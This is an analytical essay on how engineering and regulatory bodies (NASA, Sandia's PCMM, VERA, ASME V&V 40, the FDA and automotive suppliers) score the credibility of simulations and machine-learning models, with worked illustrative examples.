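Suppose NASA had a much better successor to Crater in 2003. Its developers intended it for foam fragments of up to 50 cubic centimetres, the largest they expected to hit the tiles. They fired fragments across that range at real tiles, measured every important output, and had independent experts review the work. Then a 20,000-cubic-centimetre piece hit the shuttle, and managers needed an answer within days. The scores below are invented but follow the 2024 definitions.

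| Capability factor | Score | Results factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 3 | Use | 1 |
| Verification | 3 | Input pedigree | 2 |
| Validation | 3 | Uncertainty | 1 |
| Technical review | 3 | Robustness | 1 |
| Process management | 3 | Technical review | 1 |
| | | Process management | 2 |

The use score matters most. Level 2 requires that the analysis stay within the model's limits and differ at most moderately from earlier uses. The program accepts the larger size, so the analysis meets the first requirement, but the piece is 400 times larger than any fragment in the tests, so it fails the second and scores at most 1. Even a 1 depends on whether the model's assumptions are acceptable. If the model ignores the denser lower layer of the tile, as Crater did, this may not matter for small fragments that stop above that layer. A large piece could reach it, and then the use score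 should be 0.

With more time, the analysts could vary the foam's speed, angle and density thousands of times and raise their scores for uncertainty and robustness to 3. But those calculations would cover only known sources of uncertainty and show how the prediction depends on its inputs, not whether the model still works at this size.

The capability scores are high partly because the developers defined the intended use narrowly. If they had written "any debris that could strike the shuttle", tests with small fragments would not have covered enough of the range, and the validation score would have dropped to 2. An assessor should read the stated use before trusting a capability score.

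The 2008 scale handled this case less well. Its use-history factor gave credit for past critical decisions and successful predictions, so a familiar program could score well on a completely new problem. NASA covered this danger with a separate requirement, which the 2024 standard keeps. A team that uses a model outside its validated range must attach a warning to the results, stating which limit it exceeded, by how much, and how this affects them.

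In the Columbia case, the managers would have learned about the factor of 400 from such a warning. It might not have corrected the engineers' reasoning, because the same engineers would have written the part about consequences. They believed that Crater overpredicted damage, so they could have written that the result was probably conservative. An independent review of that sentence would have been more useful than a better score for the code.

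### Does the score reveal the size of the error?

A common objection to such scales is that they rate how people worked without measuring the size of the error. Barna Szabó, for example, complains that compliance with NASA's standard does not establish reliability. Zang reports a similar objection from within NASA, where project managers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory strongly preferred reviewing raw data and numerical results to qualitative scores. They also preferred an optional checklist to the scale.

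Several of NASA's levels do depend on error, so the objection is partly wrong about them. From level 2 upward, the errors found in verification must meet the project's requirements, and validation results must compare "favorably" with measurements. But the project decides what counts as favorable, and the score doesn't show the threshold it used. The 2024 standard requires at minimum that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurement overlap to some extent. Suppose a model predicts a crater 10 ± 4 millimetres deep and tests give 17 ± 4. The ranges overlap between 13 and 14, so the comparison can pass with an error of 7 millimetres. A prediction of 10 ± 0.5 against a measurement of 12 ± 0.5 fails, although its error is only 2 millimetres.

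This also means that, since 2008, a project can once again lower its validation score by tightening its tolerance, without any new evidence. The interim standard had avoided this problem.

NASA replies to the main objection that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale assesses factors that affect the decision maker's judgment, and the uncertainty is reported separately. The 2024 text likewise states that nobody can assess credibility directly. In the paper on the Langley scale, Blattnig and colleagues explain why both the assessment and the uncertainty are necessary. A result of 4.0 ± 0.1 with 95% confidence is neither credible nor incredible by itself, because a reader also has to know how the 0.1 was obtained.

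This is a good answer when the team supplies an uncertainty estimate, but the standard also accepts a clear statement that none is available. Project managers like this option, but many researchers would abolish it. Engineers are reluctant to admit in writing that they don't know the uncertainty, and many worry that they lack the knowledge and tools to calculate it. A team that takes the option should score 0 for uncertainty, so the gap is at least visible. But the decision maker then has scores for the process and no estimate of the error, which is the situation critics of the scale describe.

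NASA's approach also assumes that more rigorous work generally deserves more trust, all else being equal. Blattnig and colleagues accept that a low-rated result will sometimes prove closer to later measurements than a high-rated one, but they expect such cases to be rare if the scale is well chosen. NASA's developers described the permanent standard in 2009, before any project had used its scale, so they had no scores to compare with later errors. They recommended that NASA monitor how projects used the scale and build a database of how wrong simulations had been before anyone tuned them to the data, and why.

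## What happened when Sandia used its model, 2008 to 2019

Sandia rewrote its 2007 table three times in six years, mostly because teams had trouble scoring real projects with it. Hills and colleagues, who made the last revision, also describe the earlier ones.

Martin Pilch began the second generation of the model in 2008. Each element of the 2007 table covers several activities, so a single score for solution verification has to cover the estimate of numerical error, the check of inputs and the peer review. Pilch divided the six elements into 25 sub-elements, each with its own description. A team that had checked its inputs but never refined its mesh could then score the two tasks separately instead of debating a fractional score. *Overview of Verification* (2009), a set of Sandia slides, describes the model's goal as judging the usefulness of a predictive capability, or confidence in it.

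In 2011 Pilch and several colleagues produced a third generation of the model, which defined maturity by the quality of the evidence. If a team said it had refined its mesh, the assessor now also had to ask for the study and judge its quality. Separately, Sandia analyst Dean Dobranich built a spreadsheet for recording the scores, and several teams used it and liked it.

### Scoring practice before the 2013 revision

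Teams still interpreted the descriptions differently and scored in different ways. Sometimes one analyst filled in the table quickly. In other cases, analysts, code developers and experimentalists agreed on the scores over a series of meetings. A manager could not have told from a score of 2 which process had produced it.

Hills and colleagues had taken part in assessments using the model or developed similar frameworks, and they also consulted some of the model's most vocal skeptics. They found that some of the model's descriptions were vague even to specialists in verification and validation. Some people were glad they had done an assessment because they learned a lot, while others called it a waste of time because "my customer trusts me". Those who scored as a team were generally more positive than those who worked alone.

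The assessments mainly improved communication within the teams, which was a disappointing result for a rating meant to inform decision makers. They changed a program's plans or gave the customer more information about the credibility of the results in only a few application areas.

The original plan for 2013 was to improve the scoring procedure and keep the 2011 descriptions. Hills and colleagues soon found the descriptions too unclear to test any procedure with, so they wrote a fourth generation of them. For each level, they added notes on what had changed from the level below and what would count as evidence.

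They also removed the word "maturity" from the column headings, which now read "Level 0" to "Level 3", because engineers took it to imply a grade. They deleted the descriptions of decisions that went with each level as well. This was the more useful change, because the descriptions had tied the scores to requirements. Dropping "maturity" probably mattered less, since a number from 0 to 3 next to a target still looks like a grade. Hills and colleagues maintain that the goal was never really to grade simulations, and blame unclear writing for the impression that it was. The goal stated in the 2009 slides suggests that at least some people at Sandia saw it differently.

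### Four trial assessments

Sandia tried an intermediate version of the new model on four applications.

| Application | Subject of the simulation | Team | Meetings | Earlier experience with the PCMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B61 captive carry | Airflow around a B61 nuclear bomb carried by an aircraft | Four staff, a stakeholder and a PCMM specialist | One introduction and one assessment, plus individual conversations | Medium |
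| Thermal-mechanical safety | Safety of a full weapon system in events driven by heat | Six staff, a stakeholder and a PCMM specialist | One introduction and one assessment | Medium |
| QASPR | A transistor exposed to radiation | Ten staff, two of them also serving as PCMM specialists, and a stakeholder | One introduction, one assessment and one follow-up | High |
| Neutron tube | A component that produces neutrons in a weapon | Six staff, a stakeholder, a customer and a PCMM specialist | One introduction and two assessments | Medium |

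QASPR stands for Qualification Alternatives to the Sandia Pulsed Reactor. In their 2016 book chapter, *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau describe it as an ambitious attempt to replace expensive and risky reactor tests of electronics with computation.

The new procedure called for at least one analyst, customer, code developer, experimentalist and PCMM specialist on each team. Only the neutron tube team listed a customer as well as a stakeholder. In QASPR the stakeholder acted as the customer.

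The specialists' role was to make the scoring consistent. They received nine hours of formal training over six sessions, each covering roughly one element. The trainers changed the model during the sessions in response to comments.

After the trial, Hills and colleagues recommended a six-step procedure. The team first checks that the project is ready for an assessment, then meets to go over the process. Next, it decides which elements matter to the customer. Working alone, members then score the parts they know about, and the team meets to combine the scores. At a last meeting, the team discusses what the assessment should change and what they learned.

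Each trial team plotted its scores on radar charts, with one spoke for each element, and wrote comments. Only one team scored each application, so the scores can't show whether another team would have agreed. The comments are more useful for judging how well the method worked.

The teams found the exercise useful and reported better communication among themselves and with the customer. Two teams also identified improvements they needed to make, and these findings did not depend on the exact scores they recorded. The B61 team discovered a gap in its hierarchy of validation tests and realised that it needed better documentation throughout the project. The QASPR analysts learned that formal qualification would require stricter checks of their input and output files.

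The thermal-mechanical team found it harder to agree on the scores. Several people scored the same sub-elements, their scores varied widely, and the team reached a consensus in what it called an ad hoc fashion. These people worked on the same project and could consult the same specialist, so separate teams would probably have differed at least as much. The team also had little confidence in scores that covered several kinds of physics or several components at once.

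Uncertainty quantification was by far the hardest element to score. The QASPR team had the most experience with the PCMM and included a specialist in uncertainty quantification, but still asked for clearer descriptions of that element. The team also found that some elements overlapped, and going over the definitions during the assessment caused delays.

The B61 team found the scale too coarse at the bottom and asked whether a 0 meant that nobody had done anything or only that nobody had done anything worthwhile. A decision maker would also need to know which, since the first may need only time and the second a different approach.

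The neutron tube team considered the process too rigorous for its intended use and too costly to apply everywhere. The B61 team said a very formal credibility assessment was premature because Sandia had no formal processes for PIRTs, the design of experiments, verification or validation. Some participants wanted a "lite" version for smaller projects.

### Customers who would not set a target

The teams agreed that the customer had to be involved, but customers sometimes would not say what level they required and left that decision to the simulation experts. The B61 team thought its stakeholder had too little interest or knowledge to set targets. This weakens the comparison between assessed and required levels, because the people being assessed may end up setting the required levels themselves.

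It may also help explain the unwritten rule, which Hills and colleagues rejected, that every analysis for the weapons program should reach level 2. If nobody states a requirement, a common default avoids an argument over which level to aim for. Rider and colleagues describe a project on predicting fracture in metal that initially set level 2 as the target for all six elements, but two of them, solution verification and validation, fell short.

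In that project, the team also closed a gap without new validation. In the PIRT, they first rated the way the test plate was held as highly important but poorly validated, which made the entry red. The model assumed that the plate could not slip in its clamps. After several experiments, the experimentalists inspected the set-up and concluded that the plate had not slipped. The team then lowered the entry's importance from high to low, which turned it green. The inspection justified the assumption for these tests, but someone who saw only the final colour could think that the team had validated this part of the model. Keeping the importance rating high and recording the inspection as evidence would have been clearer.

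### Repairs after the trial

In the final fourth generation, before it can be scored, a project needs a team leader, suitable experts, an understanding of the customer's requirements, and a PIRT for the application. It also needs some sign that the simulation can do the job, meaning that someone has meshed and run similar problems and compared a result with physical data. Hills and colleagues would have preferred to require a full verification and validation plan, but decided they could not. They required the PIRT because the new descriptions refer to it. During the trial, some teams had no PIRT, and some participants did not seem to know what one was.

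The entry conditions save teams from spending weeks on a code that can't yet run the problem, but they also leave the least developed simulations without scores. A manager may still see the prediction from such a simulation, and a missing assessment is easier to overlook than a row of zeros. Sandia could avoid this by reporting the failed entry check along with the prediction.

A new customer element rates how completely the team has defined the customer's needs, the conditions of use and the range over which it will validate the model. To reach level 3 for needs, the team must get formal feedback from the customer that the planned product meets all of them. Hills and colleagues added the element because customers had not felt that the process required their engagement. It gives a team a reason to ask the customer, but a team can lose points because its customer is uninterested, which it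 doesn't control. A team also scores 0 on one sub-element if no relevant PIRT exists, which should never happen if Sandia enforces the entry conditions.

The old element for physics and material models had repeatedly confused teams. The final version splits its contents among several elements, including one for the data used to calibrate material models and another for the data used in validation, so a reader can now see which of the two is weak. But the descriptions do not require the two sets of data to be different, so a team could still tune a model to an experiment and then use the same experiment to validate it.

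If a team can't reach a consensus, the radar chart now shows the lowest score, the mean or median, and the highest. This is probably the most useful fix for a decision maker. Suppose three members score an element 1, 1 and 3 and settle on 2. A reader who sees the range from 1 to 3, instead of only the 2, can see that the members disagreed and ask what the third saw that the others didn't. The median is a better middle value than the mean because it requires only the order of the levels.

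The new wording also fixed some problems with the 2007 table. Peer review became a separate sub-element within each element, with level 1 for a review by the assessment team, level 2 for an external review, and level 3 for an external review with certification. A team can no longer reach level 2 for review with an informal discussion among colleagues. For solution verification, the team now has to report the numerical error as an error bar and explain how valid the estimate is, but the error no longer has to be small. The project decides whether the accuracy is adequate.

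For code verification, level 2 now requires a team to report which single features and which pairs of features its tests cover. In Pilch's earlier example, three tests covered ten features in groups of four, two and four. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the tests cover 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 of them, or 29%. This figure is more useful than the 3% for all possible combinations.

Other descriptions can still be read in more than one way. The top level for geometry requires "all" major features and "most" minor ones, but the assessment team defines both words. Level 0 for the effect of uncertainties on the output reads "Impact reported for uncertainty characterization", which is presumably missing a "no". The final version has nine elements and 39 sub-elements, with 156 descriptions in total, up from 24 in the 2007 table. Each addition addressed a particular complaint, but together they enlarged a model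 that participants had already called too complicated.

Hills and colleagues also considered adding an element for the analyst's qualifications, but decided it was "too hot to handle" for the time being. NASA met the same resistance to its factor for people's qualifications. The omission matters because, as Rider and colleagues point out, numerous studies have found large differences between users of the same code, sometimes larger than the differences between models.

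### Did the scores become consistent?

The 2013 trial can't settle this question, because Sandia made many of the repairs afterwards. Hills and colleagues use "consistency" to mean roughly that the same evaluation process leads to the same results. Their report does not compare independent teams' scores for the same simulation. Having a second team score even one of the four applications from the same files, without seeing the first team's scores, would have given some evidence. Hills and colleagues do not claim that their entry conditions are enough for consistency, and they call for more experience with managed assessments.

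The report also doesn't compare scores with later accuracy. Since the levels don't measure accuracy, a fair test would be whether later measurements fall within the stated error bars more often for higher-scoring work. If they didn't, a decision maker would have little reason to prefer a score of 3 to a score of 1.

Pilch also asked whether the model helped analysts do better work, whether it helped customers engage with the results and accept them, whether it communicated how ready a simulation was, and how to weigh its benefits against its costs. Hills and colleagues had worked on customer engagement and communication, and said that only further use would show whether their changes helped. They did not answer the questions about better analysis and costs.

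They recommended freezing the fourth generation for several years to give analysts a stable target. The B61 team had complained that constant changes had hurt adoption.

### Later use at Sandia

In 2013 Sandia was drafting guidance for two weapons programs, the B61-12 and the W88 Alt. The draft called for a PCMM assessment wherever simulation contributed significantly to qualification or another high-consequence decision.

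Some engineers also wanted to apply the PCMM to other kinds of simulation. In a position paper of the same year, *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, Kelly, Rider and colleagues argued that, with few exceptions, the predictions of simulators used to design supercomputers could not be defended. Errors in these simulators could misdirect the design of the next generation of machines. A team might calibrate its model of a communication subsystem carefully but ignore the uncertainty in everything else. Kelly and colleagues thought the PCMM would prevent this by making a team look at every element.

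Sandia's later slides do not use the nine-element structure. Carnes and Witkowski's 2017 presentation, *Verification Examples from ASC Integrated Codes at Sandia*, again listed physics and material model fidelity as an element. Mullins, Beghini and colleagues (2018) prepared a template for assessment meetings, also titled *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, that uses the six original elements and the term "maturity levels". It keeps the sub-elements, mostly as discussion questions, such as whether anyone other than the analyst has checked the inputs. It lists a PIRT as a prerequisite but only advises teams without one to consider doing it first.

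According to this template, the PCMM is not "an absolute number or a score". A facilitator leads a discussion of each element, and the group notes the existing evidence, the gaps, the current maturity and the next priorities. Rider and colleagues had similarly come to see the model more as a tool for communication and planning than for assessment. This shift fits the evidence from the trial, where the discussions were useful but the numbers were hard to agree on. But the template also lists a primary purpose of the PCMM as determining whether a simulation is ready for use, which requires someone to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

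The template also states that the PCMM is not a mechanism for "poking holes" in an analysis. In explaining this attitude, Rider and colleagues call independent verification and validation one of the worst ideas their field has had, because outsiders who come to judge make enemies of the analysts, who then spend their time trying to ignore or defeat them. They want specialists to coach analysts to improve their own work. They also want a simpler PCMM, and suggest that a project may begin with only part of it.

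Coaching is probably the better way to improve a simulation while there is still time to change it. It is less suitable for telling a decision maker how far to trust the result, because a coach who helped design the mesh study has a stake in its success. This is the sort of reason the fourth generation required an external review for level 2. A laboratory could use coaches during the project and a separate reviewer at the end, though this would cost more and not remove all the resentment.

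### VERA, a civilian case

A consortium funded by the US Department of Energy developed the Virtual Environment for Reactor Applications (VERA), a set of linked codes for simulating commercial nuclear reactors. In *Initial Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA*, Jones, Hetzler and colleagues (2017) used a modified PCMM to assess VERA for three problems chosen by the nuclear industry. In the first, corrosion deposits on the fuel rods take up boron, which absorbs neutrons and shifts the reactor's power. In the second, fuel pellets swell and press on their metal cladding. In the third, the coolant boils so intensely that it no longer removes heat efficiently.

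Jones and colleagues used eight elements instead of six. They scored software quality and code verification separately because the consortium had put much more effort into software quality, and a combined score would have hidden the difference. They also gave separate effects tests and integral effects tests their own scores.

For each problem, they surveyed experts to produce a PIRT, turned the important phenomena into requirements, and assigned these to particular codes. They then collected documents as evidence and scored each code only on what the problem needed. For the problem of corrosion deposits, MPACT models the neutrons, CTF the flow and heat of the coolant, and MAMBA the chemistry of the deposits, while TIAMAT passes data between codes. Only software quality and code verification applied to TIAMAT, which scored 1 on each.

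| Element | MPACT | CTF | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Physics and materials | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Software quality | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution verification | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Validation, separate effects tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Validation, integral effects tests | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MPACT and CTF score higher for what they represent than for how well anyone has checked their numerical results. MAMBA is much less mature, and Jones and colleagues conclude that its immaturity profoundly affects predictions of the power shift. MAMBA's developers were already restructuring it. Some of its low scores also reflect too little experimental data on the porosity and structure of the deposits under reactor conditions.

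The largest gap the PIRT identified was the supply of corrosion products from the steam generators and other surfaces. The experts rated its importance 3.0 out of 3 on average, but none of the existing codes could compute it, so even perfect scores for those codes would not have closed the gap. This supports Sandia's decision to require a PIRT before scoring.

Jones and colleagues state that the neutron and coolant parts of VERA have "good capability and credibility". MPACT's scores of 3 for geometry and physics fit the claim about capability, but the claim about credibility is hard to reconcile with scores of 0 for uncertainty quantification and 1 for both code and solution verification, which they themselves call "very sparse".

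They acknowledge that their judgement of the evidence is partly subjective and that others may dispute the scores, so they list the documents behind each element and classify their significance. A critic can then challenge a particular score without repeating the whole assessment, which is an advantage over a consensus reached in an unrecorded meeting.

Scoring each code separately still gives little information about the linked calculation. Jones and colleagues write that the right way to verify and validate coupled software is a research topic. They could hardly rate TIAMAT because its documentation was too general, and they asked for a detailed account of which variables the codes exchange, in what units and under what assumptions. If one code assumes a steady state and another does not, the combined result could be wrong even if both codes pass their own tests.

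The consortium planned to repeat the assessment to track progress and decide where to spend money. *Updated Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA* (2018) kept the same three problems, eight elements and 0-to-3 scale, so VERA's developers had the stable target that Sandia's analysts had asked for.

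## Setting the required evidence by the risk of the decision, 2018 to 2026

Sandia's customers often would not say how much evidence they needed, and the laboratory had refused to include the risk of a decision in its scale. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that uses this risk to set the target without including it in the score. A team assesses how much harm a wrong decision could do and how much the decision depends on the simulation, then chooses how thorough its checks must be. NASA's criticality matrix uses the same two factors, but only to decide whether NASA's standard applies.

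The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the method in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

### From a question to a goal

The team first states the question of interest, which must be about the device or the patient, not the model. In slides presenting the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) considers "Is the device safe?" too broad. A better question is whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture (cracking from repeated loading) under the worst likely radial loads.

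The team then defines the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering the question. It states what it will model, which outputs it will use, and whether it will also rely on bench, animal or clinical data.

The team then rates the model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. This rating combines model influence (the weight of the simulation relative to the other evidence) with decision consequence (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be).

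A team uses the risk to set a goal for each credibility factor. Each factor is one aspect of the evidence, such as the number of samples in the bench tests used for validation. Pathmanathan grades this factor from (a) a single sample, through (b) several samples but too few for statistics, to (c) a statistically relevant number. According to the FDA's webinar transcript (2024), a medium risk could justify the middle level. RegDesk, a regulatory news site, notes that a team must justify any goal below the level of risk.

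Before doing the work, the team argues in writing that the planned evidence will be enough, and the FDA recommends submitting the plan to the agency for comment. Afterwards the team makes the argument again with the actual results. The team can miss a goal and still argue that the model is adequate, for example because the predictions are far from the safety limit. A 20% error hardly matters if the computed stress is a third of what the metal can bear, but at 90% the same error could mean that the real stress exceeds the limit. Oberkampf and colleagues wanted this judgement kept separate from the maturity scores, and the FDA's process makes it a step of its own.

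The FDA also widened the range of acceptable evidence. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a team will validate its model with new, well-controlled bench tests. That suits a model of how an implant heats up in an MRI scanner, since clinical data on such heating are very hard to get, but it suits a simulated population of patients less well. The guidance therefore lists eight categories of evidence, including code verification, calibration, and validation against bench tests, individual animals or patients, and whole populations. The FDA recommends that every submission cover code verification, numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour. A team may use calibration results to address the last of these, although a model's agreement with the data used to tune it is weak evidence that it can predict new results. The FDA says that calibration often only complements validation.

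Teams may define their own factors and gradations, and the FDA does not say what level any type of submission needs, so a grade of (b) in one file may not mean the same as a (b) in another. A regulator who reads the whole file can account for this, but a manager who compares two projects only by their grades can't.

### The same stent, with and without bench tests

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, and every heartbeat squeezes it slightly. Suppose a company simulates the strain in a new stent over 400 million heartbeats, or about ten years, and finds that the metal could bear 1.3 times the worst expected strain.

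In the first context of use, the company also runs fatigue tests on real stents of every size, and the simulation helps it estimate the safety margin. If the true strain is 30% higher than computed, the margin is gone (1.3/1.3 = 1.0), but broken stents on the test bench would probably reveal the problem. The model's influence is therefore low. The decision consequence is high because a fracture could seriously injure the patient. Low influence and high consequence together make the model risk medium.

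In the second context of use, the company skips the fatigue tests and relies on the simulation alone. The consequence is the same, but the simulation's influence is now high, so the model risk is high too. The table shows how the goals might change. Only the gradation for test samples comes from Pathmanathan.

| Credibility factor | Goal when the model supports bench tests | Goal when the model replaces them |
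|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Software vendor's test results | Also the company's own tests with known answers, covering the features this model uses |
| Numerical error | Two meshes compared at the point of highest strain | Error estimated from three meshes, for every size and load |
| Material data | Published values for the alloy | Measurements on finished stent material, including the variation between batches |
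| Test samples | Several, but too few for statistics | A statistically relevant number |
| Test conditions | One typical load | The full range of loads, including the worst case |
| Outputs compared | Force needed to squeeze the stent | Force, local strain, and where and when fractures start |

The model is the same in both uses, so the levels it has achieved stay the same. The evidence was enough for the first use but is not enough for the second.

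The company still has to break some stents in bench tests, perhaps of an earlier design, to validate the fractures the model predicts. The model saves money only if it then covers further sizes or designs, and someone has to argue that those are similar enough to the ones tested.

The method's weak point is the influence rating, because the applicant proposes it and a low rating makes every goal easier to meet. A company could run a few token fatigue tests and describe the simulation as merely supporting them. A reviewer should ask whether those tests would have caught an error in the simulation.

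### AI in drug submissions

The 2023 guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles and excludes standalone machine learning. In January 2025 the FDA applied the same reasoning to AI in a draft for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs. A company goes through seven steps:

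1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The draft illustrates the first three steps with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials all participants stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants, who would go home after their dose. Model influence is high because nothing else informs that choice, and consequence is high because the reaction can be life-threatening, so model risk is high.

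Even a perfect test record leaves considerable doubt about such a model. Suppose that in testing, the model rates 300 new patients as low-risk and none has the reaction. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no reactions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%, which may be too high for people sent home. The FDA wants confidence intervals on all performance estimates, and these would show the remaining uncertainty.

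An AI system checks images of every vial of Drug B for fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the AI's influence as low and the model risk as medium. These ratings seem too low for isolated faults. If the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000, a single underfilled vial has a 0.5% chance of being among them. The sample can reveal a badly adjusted filling machine, but for most single bad vials the AI may be the only check on volume.

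In a footnote, the FDA explains that decision consequence should not depend on how a company uses the model. This prevents a company from counting its backup checks twice, once to lower model influence and again to lower decision consequence.

If the evidence proves too weak at step 7, the company can add other evidence to rely less on the model, do more rigorous checks or add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. For Drug A, it could rely less on the model without changing it by observing everyone for six hours and sending home only those who also show no early symptoms.

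The FDA's draft takes the question, the context of use and the risk assessment from V&V 40, ASME's standard for physics-based models, but not its credibility factors. Instead, it lists what a company should describe, such as the training data, how the company kept the test data independent, and how it measured performance. The draft asks for effort in proportion to the risk but gives no graded levels. Its two examples stop at step 3, just before a company has to decide how much evidence is enough. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes an FDA official as saying industry had asked "loud and clear" for practical examples.

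In the draft, the FDA wants manufacturers to monitor an AI model's performance after approval and repeat parts of the assessment when needed. Sandia's six elements include nothing equivalent. Performance can change because new inputs differ from the training data or because the model itself changes, so a credibility rating for such a model needs an expiry date.

The document still appeared to be a draft in late 2026. Drug Discovery News listed it that year as "still pending finalization", and the FDA's page for the draft was labelled "Not for implementation". In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide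 work. In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for "Super Intelligence", the government's new name for AI, a key priority.

### Which elements survive when a model learns from data

Engineers increasingly train machine learning models to imitate or speed up physical simulations. For these models, Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations, grouped under problem definition, verification, validation and continuous credibility building. Their running example is a neural network trained on the output of a simplified ice simulation. It uses the ice thickness and the friction under the ice to predict how fast a Greenland glacier moves.

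The first difficulty is with code verification. Its most rigorous test checks whether the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts, but there is no such prediction for most neural networks. There is also no standard way to enlarge a network as the data grow, and training can get stuck in a poor solution, so the error stops falling. Convergence tests still work for some simpler methods, such as polynomial approximations.

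Solution verification has a similar problem. Suppose an engineer trains a network on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples and gets predictions of 10.80, 10.20 and 10.05, the same numbers as in the earlier three-grid example, which gave an order of 2 and an estimated error of 0.05. The engineer then retrains from different random starting values and gets 10.40, 10.50 and 9.90. These predictions rise and then fall, so calculating the order would require the logarithm of a negative number, and the regular pattern in the first set may have been luck.

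Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining a model on different samples of data and from different random starts, then reporting how much the error varies. As a substitute for manufactured solutions, they suggest generating artificial data from a model with known, randomly chosen parameters, training a new model on these data, and checking whether it recovers the first model's parameters or predictions.

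Engineers, they say, usually just test a trained model on data kept out of training, which doesn't show how the error depends on the amount of data or the size of the network. And if the test data come from the same simulation as the training data, a good result shows only that the network reproduces the simulation, which may itself model the ice incorrectly.

Validation therefore requires measurements that the team has not used for training or calibration. In the glacier example, the training data come from the simulation. The team then calibrates the model by finding the friction values that best reproduce measured surface speeds, without changing the network's weights. It validates the calibrated model against measurements of how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has moved in recent years. Finally, it predicts the glacier's mass in 2100, under conditions that none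 of these data cover.

The table applies Jakeman and colleagues' points to a model learned entirely from data, although they do not go through Sandia's elements one by one.

| PCMM element | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Loses its meaning if the model goes straight from a few inputs to an output; the range of shapes in the training data matters instead |
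| Physics and material model fidelity | Stays at level 0, because the 2007 table puts pure curve fits there |
| Code verification | Loses the convergence-rate test in most cases; software tests and problems with known answers remain |
| Solution verification | Has no mesh to refine; errors from limited data and imperfect training take the place of mesh error |
| Model validation | Keeps its meaning, but needs data independent of both training and calibration |
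| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Keeps its meaning, with the choice of training data and the randomness of training as extra sources |

The automatic 0 for physics is fair when predicting the glacier in 2100, since Sandia objected to using curve fits outside the range of their data. It is too harsh for a model used only within the range of its data. Engineers can also build physical laws into the training or use a learned model for only one part of a conventional simulation, and the first two elements then regain some meaning.

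### Four levels for the car industry

The car-parts suppliers Bosch and ZF and the consultancy UNITY proposed a simpler scale in *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), from prostep ivip, an association of manufacturers, software providers and researchers. The three companies wanted to give product managers a result as clear as the "pass" or "fail" of a physical test. In one case, engineers had already simulated an overload on a steering system, but the company also ran a physical test because the simulation report did not state whether the part met its requirements.

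| Level | Purpose of the simulation | Role of physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Trend behavior | Compare early design ideas | The simulation plays no part in verifying the product |
| 2: Quantitative predictions | Choose the main design parameters before building prototypes | Tests follow as usual |
| 3: Design evaluation | Predict behaviour reliably over the main working range | Fewer tests |
| 4: Virtual product verification and validation | Predict behaviour over the full range, including the effect of the main uncertainties | No further test of that requirement |

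Each level has minimum requirements for process maturity, verification, and validation with uncertainty quantification. Companies set their own requirements for a fourth factor, staff qualifications. The step from level 3 to level 4 resembles the change in the stent example.

The scale mainly reflects what V&V 40 calls influence and leaves out much of the consequence. The white paper compares a steering rod, whose failure could kill people, with a windscreen wiper arm, whose failure poses no direct danger. Simulation helps evaluate the design of both, so both need level 3. The white paper expects the steering team to do far more work to meet the same requirements, for example in determining the loads. But a manager who sees "level 3" on both reports can't tell whether the steering team did that extra work. Under V&V 40, the two parts would have different model risks and probably different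 goals.

The white paper also considers the choice of an electric motor for a car window. A wrong choice would mean losing about €20,000 and three weeks, and the paper sets level 2 as the requirement. It then treats the requirements as met because this kind of simulation is "proven and well established" for the task. That is reasonable for a cheap and reversible decision, but it relies on reputation, as NASA's old use-history factor did.

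Bosch's own method is more detailed. It has 15 activities, such as checking the mesh, the quality of the input data, and whether the test conditions resemble the intended use. Each activity has up to four levels, from a ("nothing done here") to d. This wording avoids the doubt Sandia's B61 team had about whether a 0 meant no work or no useful work. Teams choose the levels they need for each application and may leave out activities that don't apply. They also assess the remaining risk for each activity, and the person responsible for the engineering decision accepts or rejects it. A summary diagram shows accepted risks in green, rejected ones in red and unassessed ones in black.

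Bosch has no overall level yet but plans to add the four-level scale. The combination could work well if managers still see the 15 activities, but managers who see only the overall level would lose the diagram that shows which risks someone has accepted.

At ZF, a board of test, simulation and product experts checks each engineer's credibility assessment before others may use the model to verify products. ZF also warns that a physical test often covers several kinds of failure, while a simulation usually covers one, such as fatigue in a shaft. Before replacing a test, ZF's engineers list the critical failures the test catches and make sure something else covers them. The stent company would need such a list too, because its fatigue tests might also have exposed a manufacturing defect that the model doesn't include.

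### Credible parts in an unproven whole

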